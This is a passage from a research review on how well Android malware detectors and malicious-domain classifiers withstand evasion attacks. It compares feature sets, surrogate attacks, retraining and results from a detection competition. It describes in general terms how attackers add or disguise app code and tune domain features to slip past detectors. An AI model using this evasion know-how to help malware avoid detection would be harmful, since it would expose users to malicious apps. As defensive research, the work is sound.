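When the surrogate used the same algorithm and features as the real detector, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. The results by feature set, averaged over the seven algorithms, were:

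| Feature set | Number of features | Code fragments that change at least one feature | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10,000 | 3,143 | 98.8% |
| APIGraph | 11,912 | 4,804 | 98.3% |
| RAMDA | 379 | 1,739 | 92.5% |

The small set did best, but detectors using it still missed more than nine in ten altered apps. Its modest advantage may not come entirely from the features. For each feature set, McFadden and colleagues tested only malware that all seven detectors caught before any changes, so the three rows may cover different apps. The attacker also had fewer useful code fragments to choose from with the RAMDA set, although that is partly a real benefit of recording less.

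The choice of algorithm made a difference of similar size. Averaged over the three feature sets, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time against DREBIN's own linear algorithm and 98.2% against Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights evenly. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 90.2%. RAMDA's algorithm was the least resistant, at 99.9%, although it was designed to be robust.

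These rates apply to the malware that was easiest to detect. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 63.8% of the malware from 2022 before anyone altered it. This average combines all three feature sets, so it can't be used to work out how much accuracy a detector loses by using only 379 features.

The attack only adds code, so it can change a feature from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Every feature in all three sets is therefore monotone against this attack. The attack works because the detectors treat some features as signs of a benign app, so adding those features lowers the score. Selecting a different subset does not remove this weakness, because it lies in how the detectors use their features. A monotone detector trained on any of the three sets would still flag the modified app if it had flagged the original, but it would probably be less accurate, as Herzog and colleagues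 found when they made Android detectors monotone.

### Keeping the feature set secret

An attacker who doesn't know which features a detector uses is at a disadvantage. McFadden and colleagues measured this by varying what the surrogate had in common with the real detector:

| What the surrogate shares with the real detector | Attacks that succeeded | Average submissions per app |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and features | 96.6% | 3.6 |
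| Features only | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Algorithm only | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Neither, and training data from a different year | 73.0% | 8.5 |

Not knowing the features hurt the attacker about twice as much as not knowing the algorithm. A code fragment that changes many DREBIN features may change none of RAMDA's 379, so an attacker who practises on DREBIN's features may waste effort on additions that RAMDA does not record. An attacker who practises on RAMDA's features learns how to change only a small part of what a larger detector uses.

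McFadden and colleagues warn against taking the lower success rate as evidence that the RAMDA set is intrinsically robust, because the attack's success rate was high again when the attacker practised on the same 379 features. An experiment that attacks a small feature set only through a surrogate with different features would make the set look much safer than it is. Secrecy can help defenders while it lasts, but an attacker with the wrong features and the wrong algorithm still succeeded nearly three times in four.

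### When attackers can also hide features

Other attacks can lower the values of Android features as well as raise them. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that makes small additions to an app and disguises some of its existing contents, including component names, web addresses and function calls. The app still uses the disguised parts, but the detector no longer recognises them, so the matching features drop to 0. PDF detectors had the same problem when attackers wrote JavaScript keywords in an alternative form.

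DREBIN's features are therefore not monotone against this attacker. RAMDA's feature set avoids component names and web addresses, but it includes API calls, some of which the attack can hide. Scano and colleagues did not test RAMDA's feature set.

In the first test, the attacker had full knowledge of two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, which used the same 10,000 DREBIN features. The attack had to change an average of 1.0 feature to evade DREBIN and 6.2 to evade Sec-SVM. These averages are a form of hardness of evasion, and since the features are the same, the difference comes from the training method. Sec-SVM was about six times as hard to evade by this measure, but all 100 apps still evaded both detectors because the attacker could change up to 50 features.

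In a second test, the attacker knew nothing about the features or algorithm but could see the detector's score for each submitted app. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, using 100 apps from each collection. The older test apps date from 2018 and the newer ones from 2020 to 2022.

| Detector | Older apps, 10 queries | Older apps, 40 queries | Newer apps, 10 queries | Newer apps, 40 queries |
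|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 94% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Sec-SVM | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| APIGraph | 94% | 95% | 66% | 85% |
| MaMaDroid | 100% | 100% | – | – |

MaMaDroid builds its features from patterns in the sequence of API calls. Scano and colleagues left it out of the second collection because it caught only 36% of the unaltered malware there.

APIGraph's result on newer apps is the only sign in this table that features make a difference. APIGraph groups similar API calls, much as Li and Vorobeychik merged word variants. But Scano and colleagues used APIGraph's original implementation, so it may differ from DREBIN in its learning algorithm as well as its features. When McFadden and colleagues trained the same algorithms on both feature sets, the difference was only half a percentage point. APIGraph also had no advantage on the older apps.

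Grouping should work best when an attacker replaces one API call with another from the same group, which leaves APIGraph's feature unchanged but alters two of DREBIN's. Neither study tested this kind of substitution. The attack by McFadden and colleagues adds code, and the one by Scano and colleagues adds or hides items. A substitution attack would be a fairer test of APIGraph and of methods such as ERDALT that learn which features to add together.

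### Do the altered apps still work?

Android studies have usually checked altered apps by installing them and seeing whether they start. Scano and colleagues ran 50 pairs of original and altered apps on a real phone, operated both versions in the same way, and compared which functions they called. Forty-six of the 50 apps they had altered behaved like the originals. The researchers attribute the four failures to their tools and to protections inside the apps. Adjusting for this failure rate lowers their success rate against DREBIN on newer apps from 96% to about 88%.

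Earlier attacks did much worse. When Scano and colleagues ran Pierazzi and colleagues' original code on 100 apps, it produced four altered apps for DREBIN, none of which worked, and none for Sec-SVM. After they fixed two faults, the code produced all 100, but only 32 of the 50 they tested behaved like the originals (the table gives 32, the text 38). The attack was possible in principle, but less practical than the original results suggested.

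This also affects the results of McFadden and colleagues, who took their code fragments from earlier work of this kind. They calculated each fragment's effect on the features in advance and used those effects to simulate the attacks, assuming that the resulting apps would work. If only 64% did, as in the repaired version of the older attack, a success rate of 96.6% would fall to about 62%. That is a rough guess, because an attacker can try other fragments after a failed attempt. There is no obvious reason why broken apps would bias the results toward one feature set, so the comparison between the sets may be more reliable than the absolute rates.

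### Better training on the same features

McFadden and colleagues also tried 15 rounds of iterative retraining, using only the DREBIN features. Since the features stayed the same, any improvement came from the training.

Retraining improved robustness far more than any change of feature set had. An attacker with full access had evaded the original detectors almost every time. After retraining, the same kind of attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and a different attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. The retrained detectors did worse on ordinary apps at first, with average F1 in the first month falling from 80.4% to 74.8%.

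But most of the protection disappeared when the attacker could add code that the detectors had not been retrained on. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors using half of the code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who had all the fragments succeeded 91.3%. A monotone detector's guarantee would still hold against the new fragments.

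They did not repeat the retraining with RAMDA's features. A smaller feature set gives an attacker fewer ways to change the vector, so retraining might cover more of those changes, but it also gives the detector less information to distinguish altered apps from benign ones. The experiment would be fairly easy to run with the same tools.

### A competition that let defenders choose

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* argues that detectors with binary features lack a comprehensive way to test their robustness. The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, which Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised in 2025, offered a common test. Entrants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019, then ran the organisers' code to test them on apps from 2020 to 2022 and submitted the results. In the two tracks that tested evasion, the rules allowed detectors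 to flag at most 1% of benign apps.

In the first track, every entrant had to use DREBIN's features or a subset of them, and the attack changed feature vectors. The second track let entrants extract whatever features they liked, and the attack changed the apps themselves. It could modify up to 100 features per app and followed the detector's score without knowing the model or its features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report these results for the second track:

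| Detector | False-positive rate | Unaltered malware caught | Altered malware caught | Share of original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.28% | 3.76% | 4.9% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.36% | 4.88% | 6.5% |
| Sec-SVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.36% | 11.68% | 15.5% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.20% | 35.84% | 60.5% |
| DeepTrust (unofficial) | 0.98% | 78.32% | 77.68% | 99.2% |

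The last column is the second detection rate divided by the first. DeepTrust, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues' own detector, won the first track but was not an official entry in the second.

They do not list the features that each detector used in the second track. However, DREBIN, SVM-CB, Sec-SVM and DeepTrust have the same results on unaltered apps as in the first track, where DREBIN's features were compulsory, so these detectors probably used the same features again. C-PCT's detection rate differs by only 0.4 percentage points between the tracks. The entrants apparently did not use the chance to choose better features. The second track would have been a natural test of the four types of feature that *The Android Malware Handbook* (Han and Mandujano, 2023) presents as harder for attackers to evade.

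If the features were the same, the range from 3.76% to 77.68% comes from differences in training and design. C-PCT is a neural network trained on data as it arrives, using a method meant to preserve its earlier correct decisions. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks, trained to different degrees on simulated attacks, until one gives a final answer.

DeepTrust's 77.68% probably overstates its robustness. In the first track it caught only 43.28% of malware when the attacker could change 25 features, and 19.92% with 100. The score that guides the attack can jump when a different network in the sequence makes the decision, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues designed DeepTrust to hinder this kind of search. An attack that targeted each network in turn might do better. Part of the difference between the tracks may also come from limits on how a real app can be changed.

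The two tracks also ranked detectors differently. With 100 changes to the feature vector, C-PCT caught 0.24% of malware and Sec-SVM caught 5.44%, but on altered apps C-PCT caught three times as much as Sec-SVM. A defender who chose between them using the feature-vector test would have picked the one that did worse against altered apps.

SVM-CB comes closest to a method based on feature choice. It limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. It caught 4.88% of altered apps, barely more than DREBIN's 3.76%. A feature can remain a reliable sign of malware for years because attackers have no reason to change it, even if they could do so easily.

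A third track measured detectors' F1 over four successive test periods as apps changed naturally. DREBIN scored 0.793, SVM-CB 0.760, and an entry described as DREBIN with feature selection 0.687. That entry did not appear in the evasion results, so its features may have been selected for something other than robustness. Its result still suggests that a smaller feature set can lose accuracy faster as new apps appear.

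### Choosing features for web domains

*Less is More* (2022), by Chen Hajaj, Nitay Hason and Amit Dvir, applied robust feature selection to malicious domains, which attackers use for phishing and for sending commands to infected machines. It started with nine features common in earlier detectors, such as the length of the domain name and the randomness of its characters, and examined which of them an attacker could manipulate.

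How robust a domain feature is depends largely on who controls its value. Whoever registers a new domain chooses its name, including the name's length and randomness. The owner also decides how long other servers may store the domain's address before checking it again. Changing any of these costs almost nothing and doesn't interfere with the attack. A domain's age is harder to change, since the attacker has to register the domain well in advance or buy an old one.

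Keeping only the robust features reduced the set from nine to four, and F1 rose from 92.92% to 95.81% rather than falling as expected. By contrast, Incer and colleagues' Windows detector caught less malware after they changed its features and algorithm together. The domain study compared feature sets using ordinary learning algorithms, so it shows more clearly what the features alone contribute on unaltered data. With only nine features, a defender could also check the result by training a detector on each of the 511 possible sets.

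Hajaj and colleagues also proposed new features meant to be harder to manipulate, including rankings based on the countries and networks that communicate with a domain. An attacker has less control over these than over the domain's name, but can probably still influence them, since anyone can rent servers in another country.

They report that detectors using the robust features resisted manipulation. Part of that resistance follows from the selection, because changing a name's length cannot affect a detector that ignores length. A harder test would let the attacker manipulate the remaining features. Attackers could also break into a legitimate website and use its domain, which would give them its age, its history and much of its normal traffic.
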